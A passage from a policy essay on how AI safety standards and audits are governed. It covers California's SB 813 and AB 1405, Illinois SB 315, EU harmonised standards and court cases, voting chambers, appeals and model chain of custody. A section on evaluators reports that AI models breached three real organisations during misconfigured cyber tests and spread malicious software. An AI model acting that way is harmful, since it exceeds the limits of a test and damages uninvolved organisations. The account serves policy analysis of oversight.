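SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill much like Ball's proposal, but with broader protection for developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the original version, under which the state's Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI products. A certificate would have defeated any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct.

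The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't recover damages from the company or the developer. The committee also warned of a race to the bottom among certifying bodies. The Attorney General would have had to approve at least one applicant and couldn't have changed that applicant's plan. Each body would have audited its own independence.

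Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. It told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations qualified to become certifying bodies. Fathom hoped to do the work that the bill would create, though this doesn't make the idea wrong.

The senator behind the bill, Jerry McNerney, first agreed to replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified product had taken due care until the injured person produced evidence against it. He later dropped that too, as the successive official digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The bill changed in other ways as well:

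| Version | Who would approve the private bodies | Effect of certification or an audit in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Defeats most claims for injury or property damage |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney General | Court presumes due care unless shown otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new commission under the Government Operations Agency | No presumption |
| June 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using criteria written by a seven-member commission | No presumption |
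| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Relevant but not conclusive |

California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the January version of the bill, and California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the June version. The June version would have given the commission power to write safety standards as well as criteria for auditors. The commission's seven members would have been one representative each from a large AI company, a small AI company, civil society and workers, along with an academic, the Attorney General and the head of the state accountancy board. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in every industry, from healthcare to finance.

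The legislature removed the commission before the final vote. Some summaries still describe the commission, including the one at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reprints the enacted text further down. The Senate passed the earlier bill by 31 votes to 7 and approved the final one by 37 to 0.

### What SB 813 requires

The law creates a category of AI auditor called an independent verification organization (IVO). By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish the requirements for becoming one, covering expertise, methods and independence. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and measurements they plan to use.

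The agency must also decide how it will suspend or remove an IVO. Its procedures have to take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- serious false statements in an application, audit report or disclosure
- conflicts of interest
- poor record-keeping
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

Under SB 813, a developer can pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result of the assessment. The IVO still has a reason to please the developer, because the developer chooses which IVO gets the next contract. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic, itself a developer, suggested in June 2026 that governments fund evaluators or arrange a common pool of money for them, but SB 813 does neither.

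The agency must set up working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria. These must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency can add others and must consult "as appropriate" with any of a long list of groups, including consumer and labour organisations. But workers and civil society have lost the seats they would have had on the commission, and the agency doesn't have to include unions or civil society groups in the working groups. The working groups only advise, though the agency must report their findings to the legislature.

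Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its approval. The report summarises its standards and methods and describes any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. An IVO can black out trade secrets and security details if it explains why. The law doesn't require it to publish its audit findings, so the town could learn how an IVO tests models but not how a particular model did. FSC publishes more about every certified forest than the law requires an IVO to publish about a model.

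No developer has to hire an IVO, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Ball's proposal at least offered developers something valuable for joining. Under the enacted law, their incentives are a good reputation, customer demand for assessments, and some help in court.

That help is modest. If the town sued, the developer could show the jury that an IVO had audited the model, and the town could reply that the audit was careless or had missed the danger. The developer also wouldn't lose simply because it had failed to follow a standard. The Consumer Attorneys of California had asked for something close to this in 2025, when they argued that courts can already weigh a company's compliance with industry standards and don't need to give it immunity. Keeping the right to sue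 was probably the most valuable change to the bill for people outside the industry.

SB 813 gives the public no right to appeal the approval of an IVO or the result of an audit. Californians can sometimes ask a court to review an agency's decision under general law, but court review is expensive and wouldn't get them a new audit.

### A register of auditors

AB 1405, signed on the same day, offers outsiders a little more. By 1 January 2029 the Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors and an online form for reporting their misconduct. From then on, nobody can sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law.

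Any individual can use the form, so the nurse wouldn't need to be the auditor's customer or have taken part in the audit. The agency can investigate and remove an auditor from the register, or refer the case to the Attorney General. But it doesn't have to investigate, and the law gives the nurse no right to a reply. An auditor facing removal gets written notice, reasons and a chance to contest the decision or correct the fault. If the auditor is a licensed accountant in good standing, the state accountancy board investigates instead.

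The register will show which standards each auditor uses and what it bases its claims of accuracy on. Auditors also have to follow rules on independence:

- They can't audit systems or controls that they designed or operated for the client.
- They can't assign someone to an audit who worked on its subject matter for the client in the previous 12 months.
- The people doing an audit can't look for a job with the client while it lasts.

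An earlier draft also barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, an auditor can start negotiating for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. AI companies can offer far higher salaries than auditing firms, so an auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy the client.

The auditor gives its report to the client and doesn't have to publish it. The report must list any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Auditing firms can't stop their employees from reporting violations or punish them for it. Since outsiders won't see most reports, the auditors' employees may be the most likely to use the misconduct form.

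The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the state's cost of running an earlier version of the system at $5 million to $10 million a year. Under the final law, auditors pay yearly fees that can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the system. If few auditors register, the state will have to charge each of them high fees or limit its supervision.

### Illinois and Washington

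As of July 2026, California had rules for auditors but had never passed a law requiring an independent AI audit. The Illinois legislature, by contrast, passed SB 315 in May 2026, which would require yearly audits from 2028 for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and by July the governor had signalled that he would sign it.

Under SB 315, as the Assembly committee describes it, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. An outside auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied. The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs. The Attorney General and the state's emergency agency can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

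The town would learn more from this summary than from anything SB 813 requires. But the developer writes the framework and picks the auditor. If the framework requires only two weak tests of whether a model can attack a water system, and the developer runs both, an honest auditor may have to report that the developer complied.

The auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Business groups opposing AB 1405 in California had written that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and lacked such standards. These groups had an interest in avoiding audits, but they were probably right about this. Illinois would therefore create demand for AI auditors before anyone has settled what makes an auditor competent. California will define competence but won't require anyone to hire an auditor.

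The Great American AI Act, a draft US bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would have a federal centre license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each large frontier developer would need an IVO to check it twice a year. The centre could revoke an IVO's licence and refer a developer's violations for prosecution.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

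Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). A president can put a lot of informal pressure on six companies, especially those that want government contracts. But that pressure depends on what he wants, and the town can't demand that he use it.

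### What a European standard does in law

American states sometimes make a private standard compulsory by writing it into law. Clark and Hadfield cite a California rule requiring garages that repair car air conditioning to have refrigerant-testing equipment that meets a Society of Automotive Engineers standard. In the European Union (EU), a harmonised standard stays voluntary, but authorities must presume that a provider following it meets the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A provider can show compliance in another way, but it has to persuade the authorities without that presumption.

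Companies that follow a CEN or CENELEC standard are presumed to meet the EU AI Act requirements it covers only if the European Commission lists the standard in the Official Journal. The Commission requests each standard, assesses the result and decides whether to list it. It used this power when it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for quality management.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can also write its own rules, called "common specifications", if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver a standard that falls short, for example because it doesn't protect fundamental rights well enough. Providers that follow these specifications are presumed to comply, as they are with standards, while those that don't must show that their own solution is at least as good. CEN and CENELEC therefore risk losing the work if they are too slow or too friendly to industry. But this threat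 is limited because the Commission would need the same scarce experts to write a replacement.

If a listed standard turns out to be too weak, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object under the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation. The Commission can then restrict the standard's legal effect or remove it from the list. This procedure allows a challenge to the standard itself, which isn't possible before an MSC adjudicator. The nurse can't object herself, so she would have to persuade her government or the Parliament to do it.

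### Who checks European AI systems?

EU law requires some risky products to be checked by a notified body, an independent organisation (often a private company) approved by a national authority. The authority can suspend or withdraw that approval. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, as with FSC's certifiers, but can't sell the product in the EU without a certificate.

The provider of a high-risk product like recruitment software checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, without a notified body. Notified bodies are mainly involved with AI in products that already needed outside checks, such as many medical devices, and with some biometric systems.

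The nurse can also complain to a national market surveillance authority, as can anyone who thinks a company has broken the AI Act. This public regulator can demand documents and order a dangerous system off the market, powers that ASI doesn't have over a forest company. But a complaint about her job application will be of little use until the duties on recruitment software apply in December 2027.

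Notified bodies don't check general-purpose models either. The Commission can evaluate the most powerful ones itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can fine a developer that breaks the rules.

### Three judgments

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether it could interpret a privately written European standard. A Dublin builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre, and the floors and walls cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued its supplier in the Irish courts for breach of contract, and one question was whether the stone met the standard.

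The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has listed it, even though a private organisation wrote it. National courts can therefore ask the Court of Justice what such a standard means. The Court also held that the presumption of compliance didn't bind the Irish court when it decided whether the stone was good enough under the contract.

If a hospital sued the supplier of faulty screening software, the supplier couldn't win just by citing EN 18286, the quality management standard. A judge could also reject the supplier's reading of the standard, so the companies that helped write it don't have final authority over its meaning. The Court didn't say whether it could strike down a standard for being too weak.

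*Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) concerned an auditor's liability. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had received breast implants made by the French company PIP, which had secretly filled them with cheap industrial silicone. PIP went bankrupt, so she sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had approved PIP's quality system. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected PIP without warning or looked at its purchasing records.

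The Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or go through business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The Court left national law to determine whether a patient could claim damages from a notified body that failed in this duty.

Schmitt lost her case in Germany. A French appeal court later found TÜV Rheinland liable to other women with PIP implants, so the outcome can depend on the country where a victim sues. The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices, and notified bodies must now make surprise visits.

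A patient harmed by AI in a medical device may therefore be able to sue the notified body, particularly if it ignored warning signs. The nurse has no auditor to sue, because the provider checked her software itself. The judgment gives the town only a rough guide to what a court might expect of an evaluator, since testing general-purpose models isn't a notified body's job.

*Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024) was about public access to the text of standards. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the organisation that sold them, and a lower EU court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because harmonised standards are part of EU law and people may need to read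 them to know whether a product is safe.

The nurse can therefore ask the Commission for a free copy of EN 18286. The Court didn't abolish copyright in standards or order anyone to put them all online. Its reasoning depends on the legal effect of a listed standard, so it helps much less with unfinished drafts, committee minutes or the names of the experts, and she still can't find out who argued for the standard.

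### When the evaluator causes the harm

Outside evaluators can also do damage. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one model had released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations.

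If a forestry auditor performs badly, ASI can suspend it from work on every FSC certificate. AI evaluators have no equivalent overseer. Once California's system is running, the state could suspend an IVO for a lapse in cybersecurity, but evaluators become IVOs only if they apply. AB 1405 will cover an evaluator that doesn't apply if its test counts as an audit of controls needed to comply with state law, but a test of whether a model can break into computers might not count.

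The organisations that the models broke into could sue for negligence under ordinary law. They would have to show whether the developer or the evaluator made the mistake, but those two hold most of the evidence.

For now, the developers that hire an evaluator are best able to discipline it. A developer can and should stop working with an evaluator that runs unsafe tests. But it can just as easily drop one for finding too many dangers in its models, and outsiders may not be able to tell why it did so.

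## Would voting chambers and public appeals work for AI safety standards?

An AI model could help criminals attack a town's water supply, but the town has no vote on AI safety standards and can't appeal against a safety audit. Voting chambers like FSC's would give groups that represent the town a fixed share of the vote, and an appeals process like MSC's would let the town challenge an audit. But both mechanisms come from industries that differ from AI in important ways.

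### Forests and models

A threat to leave would carry far more weight in an AI safety scheme than it does in forestry, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. FSC could lose fifty certified forests and still have over 1,600. If two of an AI scheme's five members left, those two might own the most dangerous models.

FSC also depends on retailers that insist on the label. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, wrote that voluntary certification can succeed where customers demand it. They thought it suited AI because buyers can't see much of what they are buying. A customer might notice a system's bias only after many decisions, and can't find out at all how thoroughly the developer tested it. Someone buying an oak plank likewise can't tell from the wood how the forest company felled the tree. Matus and Veale (2022), in *Certification systems for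 machine learning*, use this similarity to argue that AI certification should build on sustainability schemes instead of the bodies that write networking standards.

An AI model works just as well without meeting a safety standard, whereas a phone has to meet the Wi-Fi standard to connect to the network. Mueller and Yoo (2025) favour private AI standards but accept in *Taking Standards Seriously* that some will cost companies money without an immediate benefit.

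Large buyers such as hospitals and governments could still refuse uncertified models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing audits into public procurement and requiring frontier companies that sell to governments to carry insurance for AI risks. But a hospital mainly wants a model that is safe for its own patients, so it has little reason to pay for a test of whether strangers could use the same model to attack a town's water supply. Forest campaigners overcame a similar problem by shaming retailers, but it is easier to rouse the public with a photograph of a felled forest than with a warning about an attack that hasn't happened.

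The family beside the oak forest knows which company is felling the trees, but the town doesn't know that an AI model puts it at risk, or which model it is, and any other town could be in the same position. This makes it harder to decide who should represent the affected people in a chamber, or who should have the right to appeal.

The family can also photograph the stumps and read FSC's audit report. A full report on how a model helped testers break into a water system would be useful to attackers and might reveal the developer's trade secrets. It would also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

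### Five developers vote on a safety rule

Suppose a new AI standards body adopts FSC's voting rule, without the split between North and South. Its three chambers consist of five frontier developers, 60 public-interest groups, and 100 research institutes and deployers (organisations that use AI models in their own products or services), respectively. Each chamber has a third of the votes, so each developer has 6.7 per cent of the total and each public-interest group has about 0.6 per cent.

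The members vote on a minimum safety rule that no model gets a certificate until an outside team has tested whether the model can help someone attack a water system. As at FSC, the rule needs a majority in every chamber and two thirds of all votes, and abstentions don't count towards either.

| Developers in favour | Public-interest groups | Researchers and deployers | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
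| 3 of 5 (60%) | 90% | 70% | 73% | Passes |
| 3 of 5 (60%) | 75% | 60% | 65% | Fails, below two thirds |
| 2 of 5 (40%) | 100% | 100% | 80% | Fails, no majority of developers |
| 2 of 4, one abstains (50%) | 100% | 100% | 83% | Fails, no majority of developers |
| 0 of 1, four abstain (0%) | 100% | 100% | 67% | Fails, no majority of developers |

Three of the five developers can block a rule that all the other members want. Two can block it if a third abstains, and one can if the other four abstain. An FSC chamber has the same formal veto, but a blocking group there usually has to include many members with different businesses. Three chief executives could arrange a veto by phone, although competition authorities might look into the call.

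Developers won't always vote together. A company that already runs a safety test might support a rule requiring it because the rule would cost its rivals more. Mueller and Yoo note that large firms sometimes shape standards to burden smaller competitors, so majority support among developers doesn't prove that a rule is good for the public.

FSC's economic chamber mixes producers with retailers, so an AI body that followed its model would put developers and deployers in the same chamber. If that chamber had five developers and 45 deployers, the developers would need at least 20 deployers on their side to block a rule. Mueller and Yoo similarly argue that chip makers, cloud companies, model developers and the firms that build on their models often want different things. But a deployer may hesitate to vote against the company whose model its whole product depends on.

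The veto also protects the town. In an example from Mueller and Yoo, public-interest groups make up 15 per cent of a standards body, and most of them object to a proposal. Under the usual definition of consensus, the other 85 per cent can still adopt it after a genuine attempt to resolve the objections. Requiring consensus within each group would prevent this, and Mueller and Yoo suggest that AI standards bodies consider it. They don't discuss what would happen if one of the groups consisted of only five companies.

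The Box Commons hopes to build a body of this kind, with three chambers that have equal votes, modelled on FSC's. Its *Independent Standards for AI Accountability* says the organisation is "currently in formation" and still assembling its founding board, so it offers no evidence yet of how such chambers would work.

### Removing the veto over minimum safety rules

The body could drop the requirement for a majority in every chamber when members vote on minimum safety rules, but keep the two-thirds requirement. This would help less than it seems to. The table shows how much support a rule would need, on average, in the other two chambers:

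| Developers in favour | If the rule needs two thirds of all votes | If it needs 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| 1 of 5 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 of 5 | 80% | 70% |

If all five developers voted no, one more no vote would defeat the rule under the two-thirds requirement. The body would also have to lower that requirement, perhaps to 60 per cent.

The body should keep the chamber veto for proposals to weaken a minimum rule. Otherwise, the developers could join with researchers and deployers to remove the water test against the wishes of every public-interest group. But if rules are easier to add than to remove, the body will collect useless ones. Cihon and colleagues also warn that rigid criteria can stop companies from finding better solutions. To limit these problems, each minimum rule could expire after two years unless members renewed it by the same vote that created it.

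The bigger danger is that developers would leave. FSC's veto annoys campaigners, but it gives companies a reason to stay. Mueller and Yoo think companies would hesitate to move to a more lenient body, because the public would see that they had rejected stricter rules written by a more representative one, and governments might then step in. But American timber companies did set up a rival programme, and AI developers might do the same. Public anger may be stronger where lives are at stake, but it would be risky for a voluntary body to rely on that.

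### Giving a regulator the casting vote

A public regulator could instead decide the matter when two chambers approve a minimum safety rule and the third blocks it. In the vote where only two of the five developers supported the water test, the regulator could let the rule pass. It would have to decide within a fixed time, say 30 days, and publish its reasons. It would have no power over a rule that lacked general support, such as the one that got 65 per cent.

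The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private body that writes reliability standards for the power grid, can already bypass a veto by its voters. In the United States, its standards become binding once a public regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), approves them. A draft normally needs 67 per cent in a ballot of power companies and others with an interest in the grid. NERC reports that its draft on cold weather got 44.54 per cent, barely more than in the previous ballot. FERC had set a deadline of 27 March 2025, so NERC's board used its power to bypass the usual process. It sent the standard to FERC without the voters' approval, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* (2025).

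The board had already used this power to overrule the voters in August 2024, on a draft about how equipment such as solar plants should behave during grid disturbances. The draft had failed in several ballots, and NERC doubted that it would be ready by FERC's November deadline. FERC later reviewed the resulting standard and issued a rule on it, but told NERC to clarify one part and report on the effect of the exemptions (Federal Register, 2025).

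In a filing on its rules, NERC had described this power as one for the "unlikely event" that the ordinary process failed. The board needed it twice in less than a year. Voters knew about the power, but evidently that didn't persuade enough of them to compromise on the cold-weather draft. Some may have preferred to vote no and let the board take the blame.

An AI body could copy the procedure, but AI developers wouldn't be in the same legal position as power companies. A power company can't escape a binding grid standard by leaving NERC, whereas a developer could leave a voluntary AI body as soon as the regulator voted against it. The casting vote would work only if a law required developers to meet the standard, or at least put those that didn't at a serious disadvantage. It would also achieve little under a government that didn't want AI rules, because the regulator could leave the veto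 in place.

Mueller and Yoo warn that overriding a minority can make it feel marginalised and damage a standards body's legitimacy. They distinguish between legitimacy in the eyes of participants and of society at large. Overruling three developers might well reduce the first and increase the second.

### Who counts as the public?

A developer could take over the hypothetical body's public-interest chamber by funding 61 new groups, which would cost very little compared with training a model. FSC faces the same danger, but few timber companies are as rich as the large AI developers.

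The body could bar an organisation from the public-interest chamber if it gets more than, say, 10 per cent of its income from frontier developers or their main investors. It would have to count free computing power and special access to models as income, since a university laboratory may need these more than cash. It should also apply the limit to the laboratory rather than the university, because a grant that is trivial to a large university can pay for most of one laboratory's research.

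Indirect funding is harder to deal with, because a charity may take nothing from developers but rely on a foundation whose wealth is mostly shares in one of them. The charity may still criticise that developer freely, and banning such charities would exclude some of the few groups that can understand a technical report. A reasonable compromise would be to publish all such links and bar these groups from votes that directly affect the developer they are linked to.

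AI auditors don't fit well into any of the three chambers. Ten auditors in the developers' chamber would outnumber the five developers, but they depend on those developers for work. Many of the people who know most about AI audits also have an interest in them. Brundage and colleagues, for example, include staff from organisations that test AI models and from one that arranges insurance for AI agents. Their paper discloses these affiliations, and their advice may be excellent, but they could give it without a vote. They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from the industry.

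Even strict funding rules wouldn't give affected people a seat in the chamber. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) observes that current work on AI standards rarely includes people harmed by algorithms. For recruitment software, a nurses' union could fill such a seat. For attacks on infrastructure, associations of towns and water utilities would be better candidates than a general AI charity, because they would have to deal with the damage.

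### Which decisions need a vote?

FSC's General Assembly meets about once every three years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that models spend a median of about seven weeks at the top of its capabilities index. At that pace, the lead would change about twenty times between two assemblies.

FSC members can also vote between assemblies, but even that can take more than seven weeks. According to FSC, the electronic ballot on the rules of procedure for the 2025 assembly ran from 15 August to 15 October.

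A new leader in AI doesn't necessarily make a safety standard obsolete, but its details can quickly become outdated. Mueller and Yoo cite laws under which models need extra scrutiny based on how much computing power was used to train them. In early 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computing power. A rule such as "a certified model must not give substantial help to someone attacking a water system" would still have been relevant after that change.

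Members could vote on what harm the standard must prevent, who may audit, and what an audit must publish. A technical panel could choose the tests and replace them when models become too advanced for them. If each chamber appointed three of the panel's nine members and the panel decided by majority, the developers' appointees couldn't block a new test on their own. Cihon and colleagues suggested a similar division in 2021, with lasting criteria for how a company governs its work and technical criteria that change with the technology.

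The panel shouldn't invent tests too far ahead of the evidence, either. Mueller and Yoo recall that in the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) designed an elaborate set of computer-network standards in advance, with many governments' support. The Internet Engineering Task Force approved only what already worked in practice, and its standards were adopted instead. Mueller and Yoo admit that waiting for proven methods could expose the public to harm in the meantime.

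Choices that look technical can also be political. If a model helps testers break into a simulated water system in 3 per cent of attempts, someone has to decide whether that counts as "substantial help". The panel could set a limit immediately, but the limit should lapse after six months unless members approve it. The panel should not be able to relax an existing limit until members have voted for the change.

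### Boards that oversee auditors

Manheim and colleagues would give much of this work to a permanent AI Audit Standards Board. They model it on accounting, where a standing board issues guidance as new questions arise, so auditors don't have to rely on a fixed text. The AI board would cover the finished model and also how the company collects data, trains models and manages safety. Its requirements would depend on the use, so a system that designs dental implants would face stricter checks than one that makes objects for online games.

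They also want audits that a company can fail. If an auditor finds a dangerous fault, the auditor should report it even if the developer fixes it before release, because the developer's own checks missed it. Confidentiality agreements between auditors and developers should be public, so that readers know what the auditor isn't allowed to say.

The proposal gives the public a clear place in discussions about what audits should cover, but leaves open who would fund and govern the board. Manheim and colleagues say that AI companies, auditors, regulators, governments and international agencies should work this out together. Their list omits the people whom AI systems harm, who will have little influence later if they have none when the board is set up.

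Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) suggests a similar board, either inside a public agency or separate from it. It also recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit. These proposals address the conflict of interest that FSC has never resolved. A body with voting chambers would need something similar, because even if its vote on the water test were fair, a developer could still hire an auditor who runs the test badly.

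### A thirty-day appeal

MSC expects its new objections process to take two or three months, by which time a frontier model may already have lost its lead. An appeal against an AI safety certificate would have to be much faster, perhaps as follows:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The auditor publishes a summary of its findings and its proposed decision |
| 10 | Appeals close |
| 13 | The adjudicators dismiss appeals that raise no specific doubt and combine those that overlap |
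| 18 | The auditor and the developer answer in writing |
| 26 | The adjudicators finish examining the confidential evidence and any repeated tests |
| 30 | They rule and publish a summary of their reasons |

MSC hears only people who took part in the assessment. This wouldn't work for confidential AI audits, because most outsiders wouldn't know about an audit until the summary appeared. Nor would it help to require that objectors be affected, when a model could harm almost anyone. The adjudicators should accept an appeal from any person or organisation, including the developer's own staff, and filter appeals by their content. An objector would have to point to a specific fault:

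- The auditor left out a required test.
- The tests don't support the conclusion.
- The auditor had an undisclosed conflict of interest.
- The developer has changed the model since the audit.

Suppose the town's water utility reads in the summary that the auditor tested the model's ability to break into office networks. The summary doesn't mention the control systems that run pumps and valves, so the utility appeals. The auditor replies that it did test those systems, but the adjudicators find that the auditor used an earlier version of the model. They order a new test and withhold the certificate until they see the result. The utility didn't need to prove that the model was dangerous, which it couldn't have done without access to the model.

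Three adjudicators could hear the case: a lawyer, an AI specialist and someone who knows the field at risk, here water systems. A common fund should pay them. The body that accredits the auditors shouldn't decide appeals, because it would have the same conflict of interest ASI has in MSC objections.

Ten days is very short for a small utility. Mueller and Yoo point out that tight deadlines shut out people with few resources. The scheme could pay for a permanent office of technical experts to draft appeals for anyone who asks, and waive all fees for the public. It should also accept complaints based on new evidence for as long as the certificate is valid, as FSC does.

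The developer should wait for the ruling before it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), because anyone can keep a copy once they are public. It can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, so it could release that model on day 13 unless the adjudicators had accepted an appeal about a risk of mass harm. Even then, it might offer a version without the disputed capability. An automatic delay for every appeal would invite abuse by competitors, which have also filed objections at MSC.

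A private body can withhold its certificate, but it can't stop a release unless the developer has signed a contract agreeing to wait or a law requires it. An appeal before release would also come too late for some harms. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally, since these can cause damage before any customer sees them. Appeals should cover these models too, so the auditor would have to publish a first summary when the developer begins serious internal use.

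### Evidence the town can't see

The adjudicators would need to read everything the auditor read, including material that could help an attacker, so they would need security clearance or a similar background check, and a secure place to work. The water utility couldn't have the same access, but a cleared advocate could represent it by reading the secret evidence and questioning the auditor, without revealing the evidence to the utility.

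The utility would then have to trust a ruling that it couldn't check. The auditor would still be accountable in Bovens's sense, but to the adjudicators rather than the town. Later objectors would learn little from earlier cases if the important reasoning was secret. And if governments decided who got clearance, they could keep out critics and most foreigners, even though a model released in California could harm a town in Kenya.

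Publishing as much as possible would reduce this drawback. Brundage and colleagues suggest redacted or summarised reports for outsiders and full reports for company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A useful summary would name the model version, list every test and its result in general terms, include any faults the developer had fixed, and say what the auditor left out and why.

Dangerous information needs to stay secret for longer than trade secrets. A method for attacking a water system may stay dangerous for decades, while a developer's trade secrets lose value much sooner, especially if its model leads the field for only seven weeks. The body could require the auditor to publish the commercially sensitive parts of its report after a year, unless the developer persuaded the adjudicators that they were still sensitive.

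### Should a public regulator do the job instead?

If a model can harm anyone, the affected public is everyone, and an elected government has a better claim to represent everyone than 60 public-interest groups do. A regulator can also demand documents, fine a developer and stop a release, whereas a standards body needs developers' consent, and even a well-designed chamber system gives them something in return. Tech Policy Press' *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid* argues that industry standards are useful for now but enforceable ones will have to follow.

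Private standards can also delay those enforceable rules. Auld, Casovan and colleagues write that companies and campaigners use private AI standards to fend off regulation, to influence it, or to lead by example. They thought most activity at the time was meant to influence regulation, but expected the other two uses to grow. A weak body with impressive voting chambers would be well suited to fending off regulation, because its supporters could say that the public was already represented.

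Mueller and Yoo reply that critics compare real private bodies with an ideal regulator. Actual regulators struggle to hire experts when new AI PhDs can earn up to $800,000 a year in the private sector. They are also slow. The European Union, for example, had to overhaul its draft AI Act after the release of ChatGPT. Regulators have no authority outside their own jurisdiction, and companies have great influence over public agencies as well. Mueller and Yoo cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did.

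These are good arguments against leaving everything to a regulator, but less convincing ones for leaving most of it to private bodies. Charities can't pay $800,000 either, so the gap in expertise would also exist inside a standards body. Europe's private AI committee missed its deadlines by more than a year, which casts doubt on the claim that private bodies work faster. Mueller and Yoo rely heavily on the threat of regulation and on lawsuits to explain why companies would follow voluntary standards, so their system needs a government that is able and willing to act.

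The two sides disagree more about who should make the final decision than about who should write the technical tests. A regulator could use tests written by a private panel and still decide on the minimum safety rules, as FERC does with standards for the power grid. That would let developers contribute their technical knowledge without giving three companies a veto.

But a regulator wouldn't automatically give the town a right of appeal, as California's SB 813 shows. A legislature that wanted the thirty-day appeal would have to write it into the law.

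## What would chain of custody mean for an AI model?

A safety audit protects the public only if the model people use is the one the auditor tested. Chain of custody addresses the same problem for timber and fish, but some of its methods depend on the goods being physical.

### Wood runs out, software doesn't

Volume tracking can catch a trader that buys 100 cubic metres of certified planks and sells 300 as certified. It has no counterpart in AI, because a cloud provider that receives one copy of a certified model can legitimately serve it to any number of customers, so no total would look suspicious.

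Software is much easier to identify than oak, though. A computer can calculate a cryptographic hash of a model's files, a short string of characters that identifies them. An exact copy has the same hash. If someone changes even one of the model's billions of numbers, the hash is completely different.

An AI safety certificate would also differ from FSC's label because it would describe how a model behaves, which a later owner can quickly change. FSC's label describes how a company managed a forest, and nothing a sawmill does later can change that. Frozen food is a closer comparison, because it can be safe to eat when it leaves the factory and then spoil in a warm lorry.

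### What exactly gets the certificate?

An AI product has several parts, and a certificate would have to cover all of them:

- the weights
- the safeguards, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests
- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before each conversation
- the tools the model can use, such as web search
- the program that runs the model, with its settings

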